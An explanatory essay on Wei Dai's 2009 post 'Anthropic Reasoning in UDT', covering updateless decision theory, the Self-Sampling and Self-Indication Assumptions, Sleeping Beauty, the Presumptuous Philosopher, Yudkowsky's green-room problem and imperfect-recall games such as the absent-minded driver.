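# Wei Dai's "Anthropic Reasoning in UDT" and the updateless treatment of self-location puzzles

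## Self-location, two rival probability rules, and updateless choice

"Anthropic Reasoning in UDT" is a short post that Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for work in cryptography, published on the forum LessWrong in September 2009. Dai argued that an agent who may have many copies can decide what to do without estimating which copy it is. It can choose what all the copies will do and judge the total result by the probabilities it held before it observed anything.

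The problem behind the post is self-location, the question of which observer, copy or moment you are, given a full description of the world. Two identical people in identical rooms could each know every fact about the building and still not know which room they were in. Anthropic reasoning is the wider practice of accounting for the fact that you exist and are placed to observe. Some of its conclusions are trivial, such as that nobody is born on a planet that cannot support life, or that anyone alive can be certain of having had parents. But Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, points out that it is much less clear what probability the same person should assign to having siblings.

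### Sleeping Beauty and the two rules

The usual test case is Sleeping Beauty, which the philosopher Adam Elga made well known in 2000. Experimenters toss a fair coin, put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday without telling her the day. If the coin landed heads, they put her back to sleep that evening and never wake her again. If it landed tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her once more on Tuesday, again without telling her the day. When Beauty wakes, what credence should she have that the coin landed heads? (A credence is the probability a person gives to a claim.)

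One answer is 1/2. On Sunday Beauty already knew that she would wake at least once, so she learns nothing new by waking and should keep her earlier probability. If the coin landed tails, she cannot tell Monday from Tuesday, so she splits the probability of tails evenly and gives 1/4 to each day. This answer follows the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), under which an observer keeps the prior odds of each possible world, then treats herself as a random draw from the observers in it.

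The other answer is 1/3. Beauty cannot tell whether she is waking on Monday after heads, on Monday after tails, or on Tuesday after tails. To an outsider, each of these awakenings has probability 1/2 of happening. These probabilities add up to 3/2, so she rescales them to sum to one. Each awakening then gets 1/3, and only one of them follows heads. This reasoning uses the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), under which you treat yourself as a random draw from all possible observers, which favours worlds with more observers.

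Both answers have an awkward consequence. Suppose the experimenters tell Beauty that it is Monday. A "halfer", who started at 1/2, had given Monday a probability of 3/4, so her credence in heads rises to (1/2)/(3/4) = 2/3. But the experimenters could toss the coin on Monday night, since the two branches do not differ until then, and she would be giving 2/3 to heads on a fair coin that has not yet been tossed. A "thirder" avoids this, because her credence moves to (1/3)/(2/3) = 1/2. But she has to explain why it dropped from 1/2 on Sunday to 1/3 on waking, when she had fully expected everything that happened. Armstrong describes much of the literature as an attempt to decide which intuition to give up: 1/2 on waking, 1/2 on learning that it is Monday, or the ordinary rule for updating that makes the first two incompatible. Academic philosophers still disagree. Bradley's *Four Problems about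 Self-Locating Belief*, for instance, defends the halfer answer and argues that the trouble in such cases really comes from selection effects and that self-location is a distraction.

SSA has the further difficulty of having to choose a reference class, the group of observers from which the draw is made. In Sleeping Beauty it is natural to include only Beauty's own wakings, which gives 1/2. The effect of a different choice is easier to see in a variant called the incubator, in which a machine creates one person in a room on heads, or two people in identical rooms on tails. Suppose the reference class also includes eight other people who exist however the coin lands. A random draw then selects someone in an incubator room with probability 1/9 on heads and 2/10 on tails. A person who finds herself in such a room should therefore give heads a credence of (1/9)/(1/9 + 2/10), or about 0.36. As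 the number of bystanders grows, this figure approaches 1/3. So the SSA answer depends on a choice that the facts of the case do not settle. SIA avoids this problem because its answer is the same for any reference class large enough to include every situation the observer could be in.

Even if Beauty settled on a credence, she would still need a theory of choice to decide what to do. She can be fairly sure that she makes the same decision on both wakings, and the two standard theories treat that fact differently. Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses by what its own act causes, holding the acts of other copies fixed. Under evidential decision theory (EDT), it chooses by what its act is evidence for, including what its copies do. Armstrong observes that an agent who combines EDT with SSA generally makes the same decisions as one who combines CDT with SIA. Beauty accounts for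 the second waking when she adds up the effects of her choice if she uses EDT with SSA, and when she sets her credence if she uses CDT with SIA. Her behavior alone therefore would not show which probability rule she accepts.

### Dai's proposal of August 2009

Updateless decision theory (UDT) was about a month old when "Anthropic Reasoning in UDT" appeared. Dai (2009) introduced the theory in *Towards a New Decision Theory* without using the name, and framed the problem as one for an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm, S, receives an input string X that holds all of its memories and sensory data, and has to return an output Y. Dai asked what follows if S returns Y on input X instead of some alternative Z.

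The immediate mathematical consequence of S returning Y on input X is that every program that calls S with that input receives Y, and the rest of its run differs accordingly. S's output also affects programs that never call S but contain another routine that always gives the same output as S.

Dai then treated a physical universe as a program of this kind. A world program may call S with input X in many places, once for each copy of the agent that has the same memories and sees the same things. The agent does not know which world program describes its universe, so it gives each one a prior probability. For each possible output, it works out how every program would run if S returned that output on X, scores each run with its utility function, weights the scores by the priors and adds them up. It then returns the output with the highest total. The agent usually cannot work out these consequences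 exactly, so Dai assumed a "mathematical intuition" module that supplies probabilities for them, and admitted that how to build one was an open problem.

The procedure is "updateless" because Dai's agent keeps its original probabilities over worlds after observing X. An ordinary Bayesian would give zero probability to every world in which X could not have occurred and scale up the rest until they sum to one. If a world program never calls S with X, and does not depend on the answer in some other way, it adds the same amount to the score of every output. The agent can therefore ignore that program when choosing the best output, without setting its probability to zero.

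In ordinary cases, updateless choice gives the same answers as updating. Dai's example is an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each ball is drawn, S states the probability that it will be red, and a logarithmic scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best rule over all possible orders of drawing is to give the fraction of the remaining balls that are red, so after two reds S should answer 3/8, as a Bayesian would. The answers match because S's response to the history "red, red" affects its score only in the orders that begin with two reds.

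Sleeping Beauty fits into a world program of three lines:

```
def P(coin):
    if coin == "heads": S("awake")
    if coin == "tails": S("awake"); S("awake")
```

Heads and tails each have a prior probability of 1/2, and they keep it. The expected utility of an output Y is

½ × U(one waking, on which Beauty does Y) + ½ × U(two wakings, on both of which she does Y).

The second waking is part of the tails outcome, where Y happens twice, and doesn't affect the probability of tails. How much better or worse it is for Y to happen twice depends on Beauty's utility function, which represents what she cares about. She never needs a credence about the day. In the LessWrong post *Another attempt to explain UDT*, cousin_it (2010) put the idea more boldly, writing that until Beauty learns what day it is, she can act as if it were both days and as if she were all of her copies at once. This is advice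 about how to act, and there can still be a definite fact about whether it is Monday.

Keeping the original probabilities does matter when a world that X appears to rule out still depends on what S does with X. In Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging* (2009), Omega, an honest being that can predict your choices, tells you that its fair coin landed tails and asks you for $100. It adds that if the coin had landed heads, it would have given you $10,000, but only if you were someone who would pay on tails. Once you know that the coin landed tails, paying only loses you $100. But judged ex ante (before the toss, with prior probabilities), a disposition to pay is worth ½ × $10,000 − ½ × $100 = $4,950.

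According to the LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, CDT and EDT both recommend refusing, while UDT recommends paying because the decision influences both the heads and tails branches. This does not obviously count in UDT's favour, since a person who has just seen the coin land tails may reasonably wonder why they should pay anything for a $10,000 prize they can no longer win. Dai intended the September post partly for readers whom the mugging had not persuaded.

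### From single outputs to whole policies

The theory as Dai first stated it had a flaw, which a revision in February 2010 repaired. McAllister, in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, writes out both versions. Let E be a list of execution histories, one for each world program, and let U(E) be its utility. In the 2009 version, the agent receives X and then looks for the output Y that maximises

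Σ M(X, Y, E) U(E),

where the sum runs over all E. M is the mathematical intuition: M(X, Y, E) is the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the agent returned Y on X. In the 2010 version, which Dai named UDT1.1, the agent chooses a policy f, a rule that assigns an output to every possible input. It looks for the f that maximises

Σ M(f, E) U(E),

and only then looks at its actual input X and returns f(X). The search does not depend on X at all, so the agent could carry it out once and consult the result ever after.

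Dai made the change because of a coordination problem. Omega copies you, labels the copies 1 and 2, shows each its own number, and asks each to choose A or B. If the copies choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing. A copy that sees "1" and considers only its reply to "1" has no clear reason to prefer either letter, because the payoff also depends on the reply to "2". An agent that compares whole policies avoids this difficulty, because "A on 1, B on 2" earns each copy $10 and "A on both" earns nothing. "B on 1, A on 2" also earns each copy $10, but the copies run the same procedure and will break the tie in the same way.

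The two versions agree when every copy receives the same input, because a policy then consists of one output for that input, and searching over policies is the same as searching over outputs. Sleeping Beauty has the same evidence at each waking, so both formulas give the sum above.

### Where the idea came from

Dai was interested in the copying of minds well before UDT existed. In a comment under *List of Problems That Motivated UDT* (2012), Dai traced this interest to a piece written in 1997, without AI in mind, about how people would handle probabilities once minds could be copied. The list itself includes Sleeping Beauty and "indexical uncertainty in general" (uncertainty about self-location), alongside standard decision theory puzzles such as the Prisoner's Dilemma. In a comment under *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023), Dai called anthropic reasoning the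 original reason for thinking in an updateless direction.

Another well-known puzzle about self-location is the Doomsday Argument. According to Bostrom's 2001 abstract in the *Anthropic Preprint Archive*, its conclusion is that people have systematically underestimated the risk of humanity going extinct soon. The argument relies on SSA. Suppose that either 200 billion or 200 trillion humans will ever live, with equal prior probability, and that you are roughly the 100 billionth. If you are a random draw from all humans, your exact birth rank is a thousand times more likely on the smaller total, so you should favour that total by a thousand to one.

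Dai's first attempt at such puzzles was a sampling rule, which Issa Rice's *Timeline of decision theory* dates to a mailing-list message of January 1999. It later became known as UDASSA, for "universal distribution" plus "absolute self-selection assumption". Hal Finney's *Summary of UDASSA* defines the universal distribution as giving each pattern of information a weight equal to the probability that a universal Turing machine, an idealised general-purpose computer, will output it when running a random program. Patterns that a short program can produce therefore weigh more. Under the absolute self-selection assumption, you reason as if your present experience were a random draw from all experiences, in proportion to that weight. Rice's wiki page *UDASSA* quotes Dai as saying that this was the main approach "until I gave it up in favor of UDT".

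Dai had objected to the sampling rule in 2007. Suppose a mad scientist has scanned your brain and is running you as a computer simulation. He throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9, and will support your family if you guess correctly whether it landed on 0. If it did, he makes 90 extra copies of you before you answer, and all of them are bound to give the same answer. Across the ten equally likely results there are 100 copies of you, 91 of them in the case where the die shows 0. The sampling rule therefore makes you 91 per cent confident of 0, which favours answering "yes". Dai would answer "no", because that supports your family in nine results out of ten and the number of copies makes no difference to what the family receives.

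## The Presumptuous Philosopher, the case in Dai's post

Dai applied updateless choice to a thought experiment that the philosopher Nick Bostrom devised as an objection to SIA. The wording Dai quotes appears in Bostrom (2000), *Observational Selection Effects and Probability*, a doctoral thesis whose acknowledgements include Dai. In the thought experiment, physicists in the year 2100 have narrowed the search for a theory of everything to two candidates. Both describe a finite universe, but theory T1 implies a trillion trillion observers (10²⁴) and theory T2 implies a trillion trillion trillion (10³⁶). The physicists have no theoretical reason to prefer either, and they are planning a simple experiment that will rule one out. A philosopher tells them not to bother, saying that T2 is already about a trillion times more likely than T1.

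### Why SIA favours the larger universe

The philosopher is applying SIA correctly. Under SIA, you multiply the prior probability of each theory by the number of observers it implies:

P(T2) / P(T1) = (½ × 10³⁶) / (½ × 10²⁴) = 10¹²

The probability of T1 therefore falls from one half to about one in a trillion before anyone runs the experiment. SSA leaves the odds even, since observers are certain to exist under either theory.

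Bostrom's point was that the Presumptuous Philosopher has the same structure as the incubator. Suppose the machine creates either one person or a million people, depending on a coin toss. Under SIA, a person who wakes up in one of the rooms should be 99.9999 per cent sure that there are a million. In his 2002 book *Anthropic Bias*, Bostrom adds that she should still be extremely sure even if the prior probability of the million was only one in a thousand. (The figure is then about 99.9 per cent.) He saw no relevant difference between this case and the philosopher's. Anyone who rejects the philosopher's argument should therefore not use SIA in the incubator either.

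SIA does have one attraction, which is that it exactly cancels the Doomsday Argument. In the earlier example, SIA favours the larger total by a thousand to one, which restores the odds you had before considering your birth rank. But the two cancel only if you know your birth rank. Nobody in the Presumptuous Philosopher knows their rank among all observers in the cosmos, so nothing offsets SIA's shift towards T2.

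Bostrom also tried to explain where SIA goes wrong. He argued that it would be sound if a messenger had picked someone at random from all possible observers, checked whether that person existed, and reported that they did. But the messenger could have reported that the person did not exist, and you could never have discovered that about yourself. Bostrom concluded that you should think of yourself as drawn at random from the observers who actually exist. He added that SIA would make you certain that the universe is infinite if you gave this any definite prior probability, and he thought it absurd to settle an open scientific question by reasoning alone.

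Some readers of Dai's post were less troubled. One thought that the philosopher was stating the obvious. Another pointed out that the known universe has kept getting bigger, so anyone who had always bet on a larger one would have done very well. Someone objected that the Steady State theory implied a larger universe than the Big Bang theory, yet the Big Bang theory won. The reply was that the philosopher only expects the universe to turn out large in the end, and need not favour the theory with the larger universe every time. This is a reasonable defence of a general hunch, but Bostrom's philosopher does favour the larger universe in a choice between two particular theories, at odds of a trillion to one.

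### A dollar, a death and a trillion deciders

Dai turned the case into a decision about whether to run the experiment, which costs one dollar. If people skip it and assume T2, they lose nothing if T2 is true. If T1 is true, they build a power plant based on the wrong theory, and it blows up and kills someone. Each theory has a prior probability of one half. Dai also assumed that the agent's decision procedure runs about a trillion times as often in a T2 universe as in a T1 universe, because that many more people face the same choice.

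Let n be the number of deciders if T1 is true, and let L be the value of a life in dollars. If the agent adds up the costs to everyone, the expected costs of the two policies are:

- run the test: ½ × n × $1 + ½ × 10¹²n × $1
- skip the test: ½ × n × L + ½ × 0

Skipping the test is cheaper whenever L is less than a trillion and one dollars. If a life is worth $10 million, running the test costs about 100,000 times as much.

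Now suppose the agent cares about the average cost per decider in each universe. Running the test costs ½ × $1 + ½ × $1 = $1, and skipping it costs ½ × L, so the agent should run the test if a life is worth more than $2.

The agent assigns T1 and T2 a probability of one half each in both calculations, and the answer changes only because the agent values large numbers of people differently. Agents who update reach the same two answers in a different way. Someone who uses SIA and considers only the effects of their own act gives T1 a probability of 1/(10¹² + 1), and so skips the test if L is below a trillion and one dollars. Someone who uses SSA in the same way keeps the probability at one half and compares $1 with ½ × L. The extra people in T2 can affect the decision through the agent's beliefs or its values, but they should not affect it through both. An agent who updated by SIA and also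 added up the costs to everyone would skip the test for any life worth less than about 10²⁴ dollars.

The 2009 post deals only with the adding-up version. Dai introduced averaging in a later comment, using a bet that pays everyone $1 if T2 is true and costs everyone $1 if T1 is true. An agent who cares about total welfare accepts, because there are far more winners than losers, while an agent who cares about average welfare is indifferent. If someone offers the same bet again later, the agent has no reason to ask for different odds unless it has seen something more likely under one theory than the other. Dai suggested that most people have both kinds of intuition, which would explain why SIA seems right in some thought experiments and wrong in others. But Dai admitted that it was unclear what selfish values would mean for an updateless agent, so the comment does not cover people who care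 only about their own dollar. In Armstrong's later treatment of the case, the answer also depends on how much the agents care about one another.

### Torture, dust specks and the link to ethics

The first part of the post's full title, "Torture vs. Dust vs. the Presumptuous Philosopher", refers to a question from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher and the founder of LessWrong. He asked whether it is worse for one person to be tortured for fifty years or for 3^^^3 people each to get a barely noticeable speck of dust in the eye. The number 3^^^3 is an exponent tower of 3s more than seven trillion levels high. Yudkowsky answered that the specks are worse, because a tiny harm multiplied by such a number exceeds any harm to one person. In Dai's parallel, losing a dollar corresponds to the speck and dying to the torture, since people who skip the test save a trillion individuals a dollar each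 for every individual they kill.

Yudkowsky defended this kind of addition in *The “Intuitions” Behind “Utilitarianism”*, partly by showing how badly people handle quantities. In one study, people would pay only 28 per cent more to protect all 57 wilderness areas in Ontario than to protect one. He also argued that the value of saving a life does not depend on how many other lives exist on the far side of the universe. This is a direct objection to averaging, which makes each dollar in T2 matter a trillion times less because of strangers who live elsewhere. The study is weaker evidence against averaging, because it shows only that people neglect numbers when they judge by feel, and someone may favour averaging on principle after multiplying correctly.

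A commenter on Dai's post described a case that favours averaging. It has an endless list of theories, in which the nth theory has a prior probability of 1/2ⁿ and implies 10¹²ⁿ observers. The number of observers grows much faster than the probability shrinks, so SIA cannot assign probabilities that sum to one. Total welfare has a similar problem, because a cost of one dollar per person has an infinite expected total, although the average cost is still one dollar. Another commenter took this as some support for measuring welfare as a fraction of all the observers in a universe.

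Dai's case also differs from Yudkowsky's, in which the chooser decides which of two harms will actually happen. Dai's chooser weighs deaths that can occur only if T1 is true against a trillionfold saving that is available only if T2 is true. To accept the parallel, a person has to believe that small harms to different people add up and that a harm with a probability of one half should count half as much as a certain one, and Yudkowsky accepts both.

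Dai's general conclusion was that UDT turns problems of anthropic reasoning into ethical problems. Dai saw three ways to respond.

If you have firm views about evidence and weaker views about morality, you can adjust your morality to fit. Someone who is sure that the philosopher is wrong would then have to value people in a way that keeps the trillionfold larger population from dominating the decision. Dai had argued for discounting individuals by a measure of complexity, which is similar to the sampling rule in UDASSA. As a rough illustration, it takes about 40 more binary digits to pick out one person from a population a trillion times larger. If each digit halves a person's weight, each person in the larger population counts for about a trillionth as much, and the total weight stays the same.

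If you are more confident in your moral views than in your epistemology, you can adjust your epistemology instead. Someone who is sure that every life and every dollar counts equally in any universe will act as though SIA were true, and might as well adopt its probabilities. Dai had also argued that the choice of a prior may be more or less arbitrary, since there is probably no objective morality to determine it.

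The remaining response is that epistemology should not depend on morality in this way and the whole approach is a mistake. Dai had wavered between the two kinds of adjustment, unsure which was right, but thought the approach was on the right track.

Dai found this hard to settle because expected utility multiplies the probability of each universe by the value of what happens there. If you make T2 a trillion times more probable relative to T1, and also make everything in it matter a trillion times less, all your choices stay the same. Your choices therefore can't show whether you adjusted the probability or the value.

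### Objections in the thread

One commenter rejected the link between the two subjects, saying that morality should rest on epistemology and not the reverse. The commenter also thought that comparing dollars with deaths was a distraction, and proposed a choice with a single currency. Each person can accept one dust speck if the universe is the large one, or a hundred specks if it is the small one. This removes the question of whether many small harms can outweigh a great one, but the choice still depends on the agent's values, because the agent has to decide how to count people. If it adds up the specks, the expected total is ½ × 10¹²n for the first option and only ½ × 100n for the second, so it should choose the hundred specks. If it averages them, the expected numbers per person are ½ and 50, so it should choose the single speck.

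Another commenter worried that the link would let a bad intuition in one area distort the other, and said that intuitions should be used to generate experiments. Dai asked what experiments could bear on intuitions like these, and got no answer in the thread. Someone else noted that the link can also expose a mistake. A person who accepts SIA and maximises utility has to skip the test, which looks to everyone else like taking a 50 per cent risk of killing someone to save a dollar. If that seems plainly wrong, the person has to give up part of that position.

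A commenter called SforSingularity objected to the updateless approach itself. SforSingularity cared only about the actual world, and so might as well update on existing in it. In the case of T1 and T2, this meant caring about whichever universe was real, paying the dollar and rejecting SIA. Dai replied that if you expect to face situations like counterfactual mugging, you would want your future self to care about worlds other than the one it turns out to be in, because this makes you better off now.

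Dai's reply works best for people who can expect the mugging. According to the LessWrong entry *Counterfactual Mugging*, Yudkowsky has argued that most people would agree to pay if Omega made such offers regularly. But in Nesov's original *Counterfactual Mugging*, you hear about the game only after the coin has landed, so you had no chance to commit in advance. The reply also has little bearing on T1 and T2. The agent is as unsure about the two theories when it chooses as it was before, so its earlier self has no reason to want it to choose differently.

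SforSingularity's argument has a more basic problem. Caring only about the actual world does not settle whether to pay, because nobody yet knows which universe is actual. If it is T2, running the test costs a dollar to each of a trillion times as many real people as in T1. Someone who adds up the welfare of everyone in the actual universe will still skip the test. To justify paying the dollar, SforSingularity would also have to care about average welfare, or only about a limited group nearby.

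The most damaging objection came from a commenter who agreed that UDT corrects some mistaken assumptions in the usual decision theories, but said that it answers none of the questions and passes them all to an unspecified "preference". Dai replied that the exercise can still teach us something about both anthropic reasoning and preferences, since a strong argument for or against SIA would have implications for what a person should value. That is true, but the exercise only shows which beliefs and values are consistent with each other. Someone who does not already know whether to add up welfare or average it will not learn from UDT whether to run the test.

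## Copies in green and red rooms, and whether updating is at fault

In the Presumptuous Philosopher, the choice depends on whether you add up welfare or average it. Within days of Dai's post, Yudkowsky published a case in which there are always twenty people, so adding and averaging lead to the same choice. An agent who updates still prefers one choice before the experiment and the opposite choice during it.

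### Yes in the green room, no beforehand

Instead of flipping a coin, Yudkowsky looks up a binary digit of pi that neither of you knows. If the digit is 1 ("heads"), he makes 18 copies of you in green rooms and 2 in red rooms. If it is 0 ("tails"), he makes 2 in green rooms and 18 in red rooms. You wake in a green room. He then asks all the copies in green rooms whether he should pay each of them $1 and take $3 from each copy in a red room. He will do so only if everyone he asks says yes. You care about all twenty copies equally.

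On heads, the deal is worth 18 × $1 − 2 × $3 = $12 to the copies as a group. On tails, it is worth 2 × $1 − 18 × $3 = −$52.

Your credence in heads should apparently be 90 per cent, since 18 of the 20 copies wake in green rooms on heads and only 2 of the 20 on tails. The other copies in green rooms have the same evidence and reason as you do, so if you say yes, they all will. The expected value of saying yes is then

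0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60.

Before the experiment, heads and tails were equally likely. The expected value of the policy "say yes if you wake in a green room" was

0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20.

So beforehand you want your copies to refuse, but once you are in a green room you want to accept. Yet nothing unexpected has happened, because some copies were going to wake in green rooms whichever way the coin landed.

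Replacing SIA with SSA does not help. If the reference class is all twenty copies, a random draw picks someone in a green room with probability 18/20 on heads and 2/20 on tails, so the probability of heads given a green room is again 90 per cent. SSA gives 50 per cent only if the reference class is limited to the copies in green rooms, since you are then certain to be in a green room on either result.

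Yudkowsky concluded that an agent that updates on this kind of evidence and can foresee the experiment will modify itself so that its later versions do not update. He had first suspected that the conflict came from the varying number of winners in the green rooms. To rule this out, he imagined an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips. If all the green-roomers say yes, heads creates one paperclip and tails destroys three. The copies gain and lose nothing, but the conflict remains. In a green room, the agent values the deal at 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6 paperclips, but before the experiment it values the deal at 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1.

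Yudkowsky was uneasy about this conclusion, for a reason he had given the day before. A Boltzmann brain forms by chance out of chaos and lasts for perhaps a single thought. Nearly all such brains would have disordered experiences, so your orderly experience seems to be strong evidence that you are not one. But someone who refuses to update on the colour of their room because somebody was bound to see that colour could refuse to update here too, because some Boltzmann brain was bound to have an orderly experience. One reply in the thread was that a UDT agent does not have to decide which kind of brain it is, because its choice covers both kinds and most of the good it can do is through the ordinary brains. This tells the agent how to act but not what to expect to see next, which was a large part of Yudkowsky's worry.

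### The same problem with marbles

A commenter called Psy-Kosh then proposed a version without copies. Twenty people meet and agree on a strategy. One bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red, and another holds 2 green and 18 red. A coin flip decides which bucket to use, and each person draws a marble without looking and keeps it. Everyone who draws green is then asked Yudkowsky's question, with the same payments and need for unanimity.

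Both sums are unchanged, but here the 90 per cent comes from an ordinary use of Bayes' rule, and nobody has to wonder which observer they are. Psy-Kosh concluded that if the case counts against updating on self-location, it counts against updating in general. Yudkowsky added a note to his post saying that Psy-Kosh had turned the problem into a non-anthropic one.

Supporters of UDT can accept this, since an agent following the theory never updates before choosing. For anyone else, it is a reason to doubt that the 90 per cent figure is the mistake. The dispute has continued on LessWrong. According to *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments*, a writer called Ape in the coat has since tried to remove the inconsistency by abandoning standard probability theory.

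That seems too drastic, because the 90 per cent works well for other bets. One commenter imagined twenty students who all sleep in one of two hotels, chosen each night by a coin toss. One hotel has 18 green rooms and 2 red ones, and the other has the reverse. Suppose each student who wakes in a green room makes a separate bet, which pays $12 if the hotel is the mostly green one and costs $52 if it is not. A student who always bets wins nine times out of ten and makes $5.60 per bet on average. Together the students make ½ × 18 × $12 − ½ × 2 × $52 = $56 a night on average. If the students in green rooms instead share a single bet on the same terms, they lose an average of $20 a night. Their credences are the same in both cases, but when they share the bet, 18 correct students win $12 between them instead of $12 each.

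### Counting the copies twice

This suggests a different diagnosis, that you count the copies twice when you calculate the expected payoff in the green room. Your credence in heads is 90 per cent because heads puts nine times as many copies in green rooms. You then count the other 17 copies again when you credit your "yes" with the whole $12, which depends on them making the same choice.

Bostrom suggested a correction in conversation with Yudkowsky. Each copy in a green room would take responsibility for only its share of the result, which is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. The expected value of saying yes becomes

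0.9 × $12/18 − 0.1 × $52/2 = $0.60 − $2.60 = −$2,

and the agent refuses, as it wanted to beforehand. The two answers will always agree, because dividing by the number of deciders cancels the weight that updating gave them. Here 0.9/18 and 0.1/2 are both 0.05, so heads and tails count equally again. The result is the original −$20 divided by ten, the average number of copies in green rooms.

Yudkowsky disliked the suggestion, and others in the thread found it ad hoc. It looks more natural if the rules change slightly so that one green-roomer, picked at random, decides for everyone. If you have a green marble, the chance that you are the decider is 1/18 on heads and 1/2 on tails. Learning that you are the decider multiplies the 9 to 1 odds in favour of heads by (1/18)/(1/2) = 1/9, which makes them even. This second ordinary update cancels the first, and you refuse.

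Under Yudkowsky's own rule, where everyone has to agree, a causal decision theorist does not share responsibility in this way. If it expects the others to say yes, its answer decides the outcome on both heads and tails, so saying yes is worth the full $5.60. If it expects them to say no, its answer makes no difference. So "everyone says yes" and "everyone says no" are both stable, even though the first loses $20 on average. An evidential decision theorist that keeps the probability of heads at one half avoids this loss, because it counts the other copies only when it works out the effect of its choice.

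### SUDT, Taylor's theorem and the forgetful driver

Yudkowsky founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and two researchers there took these questions further. Benja Fallenstein called Dai's UDT the best known approach to anthropic problems, but wanted something simpler to calculate with. Fallenstein's Simple Updateless Decision Theory (SUDT) leaves out the world programs and the mathematical intuition module. It assumes that you already know the result o(w, π) of following each policy π in each possible world w, and tells you to choose the policy that maximises

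Σ P(w) u(o(w, π)),

where P(w) is the prior probability of world w and u is your utility function.

Fallenstein applied this to an extreme version of Psy-Kosh's problem. Omega gathers a million people and tosses a coin with a 1 in 1,000 chance of landing heads. On heads, it asks all of them to answer "heads" or "tails". On tails, it asks one person chosen at random. The world survives only if everyone asked gives the answer that matches the coin. If Omega asks you, the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the coin landed heads, because on tails it would almost certainly not have asked you. But if everyone acts on those odds and answers "heads", the world has a 1 in 1,000 chance of surviving. If everyone answers "tails", the chance is 999 in 1,000. Again, a correct credence can lead to a terrible policy when everyone acts on it.

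In 2016, Jessica Taylor of MIRI studied decision problems in which the agent sees only its current observation, remembers nothing earlier, and can expect to finish in a finite number of steps. She showed that in these problems every policy that is best ex ante, the kind an updateless agent chooses, is also consistent with CDT and SIA. If an agent follows such a policy, uses SIA to work out where it might be, and considers changing its action just this once, it will find no reason to do so.

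The proof uses a very small change to a policy, making one action slightly more likely whenever the agent sees a certain observation. Because the change is so small, the agent will almost never act differently more than once. The change in expected utility is therefore the gain from acting differently at each point, weighted by how often the agent reaches that point. SIA uses the same weights. If a causal agent could gain by departing from the policy once, a small shift in that direction would improve the policy ex ante, so the original policy could not have been the best one.

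The converse is false, as a forgetful driver shows. The driver passes two exits that look identical and cannot remember whether she has already passed one. She gets 1 for leaving at the first exit, 0 for leaving at the second and 2 for driving past both. If she drives on with probability p at each exit, her expected payoff is

(1 − p) × 1 + p(1 − p) × 0 + p² × 2 = 1 − p + 2p².

The best policy is always to drive on, which earns 2. But if her policy is always to exit, she knows she is at the first exit, because she never gets any further. If she drives on just this once, she expects to leave at the second exit and get 0, whereas exiting now gets her 1. She therefore has no reason to change her policy, even though it earns only half of what she could have. She also has no reason to change a policy of driving on with probability 1/4. Under that policy, SIA gives a probability of 4/5 to being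 at the first exit, and both actions have an expected value of 0.8. Yet the policy earns an average of only 0.875, less than she would earn with any other probability of driving on.

Dai gave this example in reply to *CDT=EDT=UDT*, a forum post that used Taylor's result to argue that the three theories are essentially equivalent once CDT is paired with SIA and EDT with SSA. The post now carries a correction that credits Dai with ranking UDT in its original form as strongest, followed by EDT with SSA and then CDT with SIA. EDT with SSA solves the driver's problem because the driver assumes she will do the same thing at both exits, but it can still fail when copies see different things and have to coordinate.

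The green-room problem has the same structure as the driver's problem. If each green-roomer says yes with probability p, the deal is worth 6p¹⁸ − 26p² dollars ex ante. At p = 1 this is −$20, and lowering p slightly makes it worse, because eighteen people are less likely than two to all say yes. An agent who considers only small changes can therefore get stuck at p = 1, even though p = 0 would lose nothing.

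### Games with imperfect recall

Game theorists had reached part of this result earlier. Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein introduced the absent-minded driver in 1997, in work on "imperfect recall", which means that a player forgets something they once knew. More recent work by Vincent Conitzer, Caspar Oesterheld and their colleagues sets out how the different kinds of stability are related. Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues (2023), in *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games*, compare three standards for a policy:

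- it is the best ex ante;
- it is stable for an EDT agent who uses "double halving", which is roughly SSA with the smallest possible reference class;
- it is stable for a CDT agent who uses "thirding", which weights each position by how often the player reaches it, as SIA does.

Any policy that meets the first standard meets the second, and any that meets the second meets the third, but the reverse is not true in either case. In one of their games, the player chooses among three actions at one kind of decision point, taking two of them with probabilities l and r. At another kind of decision point, she chooses between two actions with probabilities x and y. Her expected payoff is 5lrx + ry.

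If the player always takes the third action at the first kind of decision point and sets x = 1, she gets nothing. A causal agent sees no reason to change, because getting the payoff of 5 requires departing from this policy in different ways on two visits. An evidential agent would change its action on both visits and do better. But it can get stuck too. With r = 1 and y = 1 the payoff is 1, and no change at only one kind of decision point improves it. The best policy, l = r = ½ and x = 1, earns 1.25, but to reach it from there the player has to change what she does at both kinds of point together.

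The weaker standards are useful because finding the best policy is NP-hard, as Tewolde and colleagues show, so no known method is efficient on every large problem. CDT with thirding is stable at exactly those policies that no small change improves to first order, so a computer can look for one by moving uphill in small steps. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests this approach on 61 problems, some of them about AI agents that cannot tell a test from real use. A commercial solver that guarantees the best policy failed on all but tiny problems. Regret matching, a family of methods, found causally stable policies, often many times faster than standard uphill search. These policies may still be poor, as the driver's are.

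All of this assumes that the other deciders are exact copies, or the same person at different times. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask whether it extends to predictors. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1,000,000 in a closed box if it expects you to take only that box, and leaves it empty if it expects you also to take an open box containing $1,000. CDT normally recommends taking both, since your choice cannot change what is already inside. But perhaps the predictor works by simulating you, and you are the simulation. If you give this a probability of one half, taking only the closed box is better by

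0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500.

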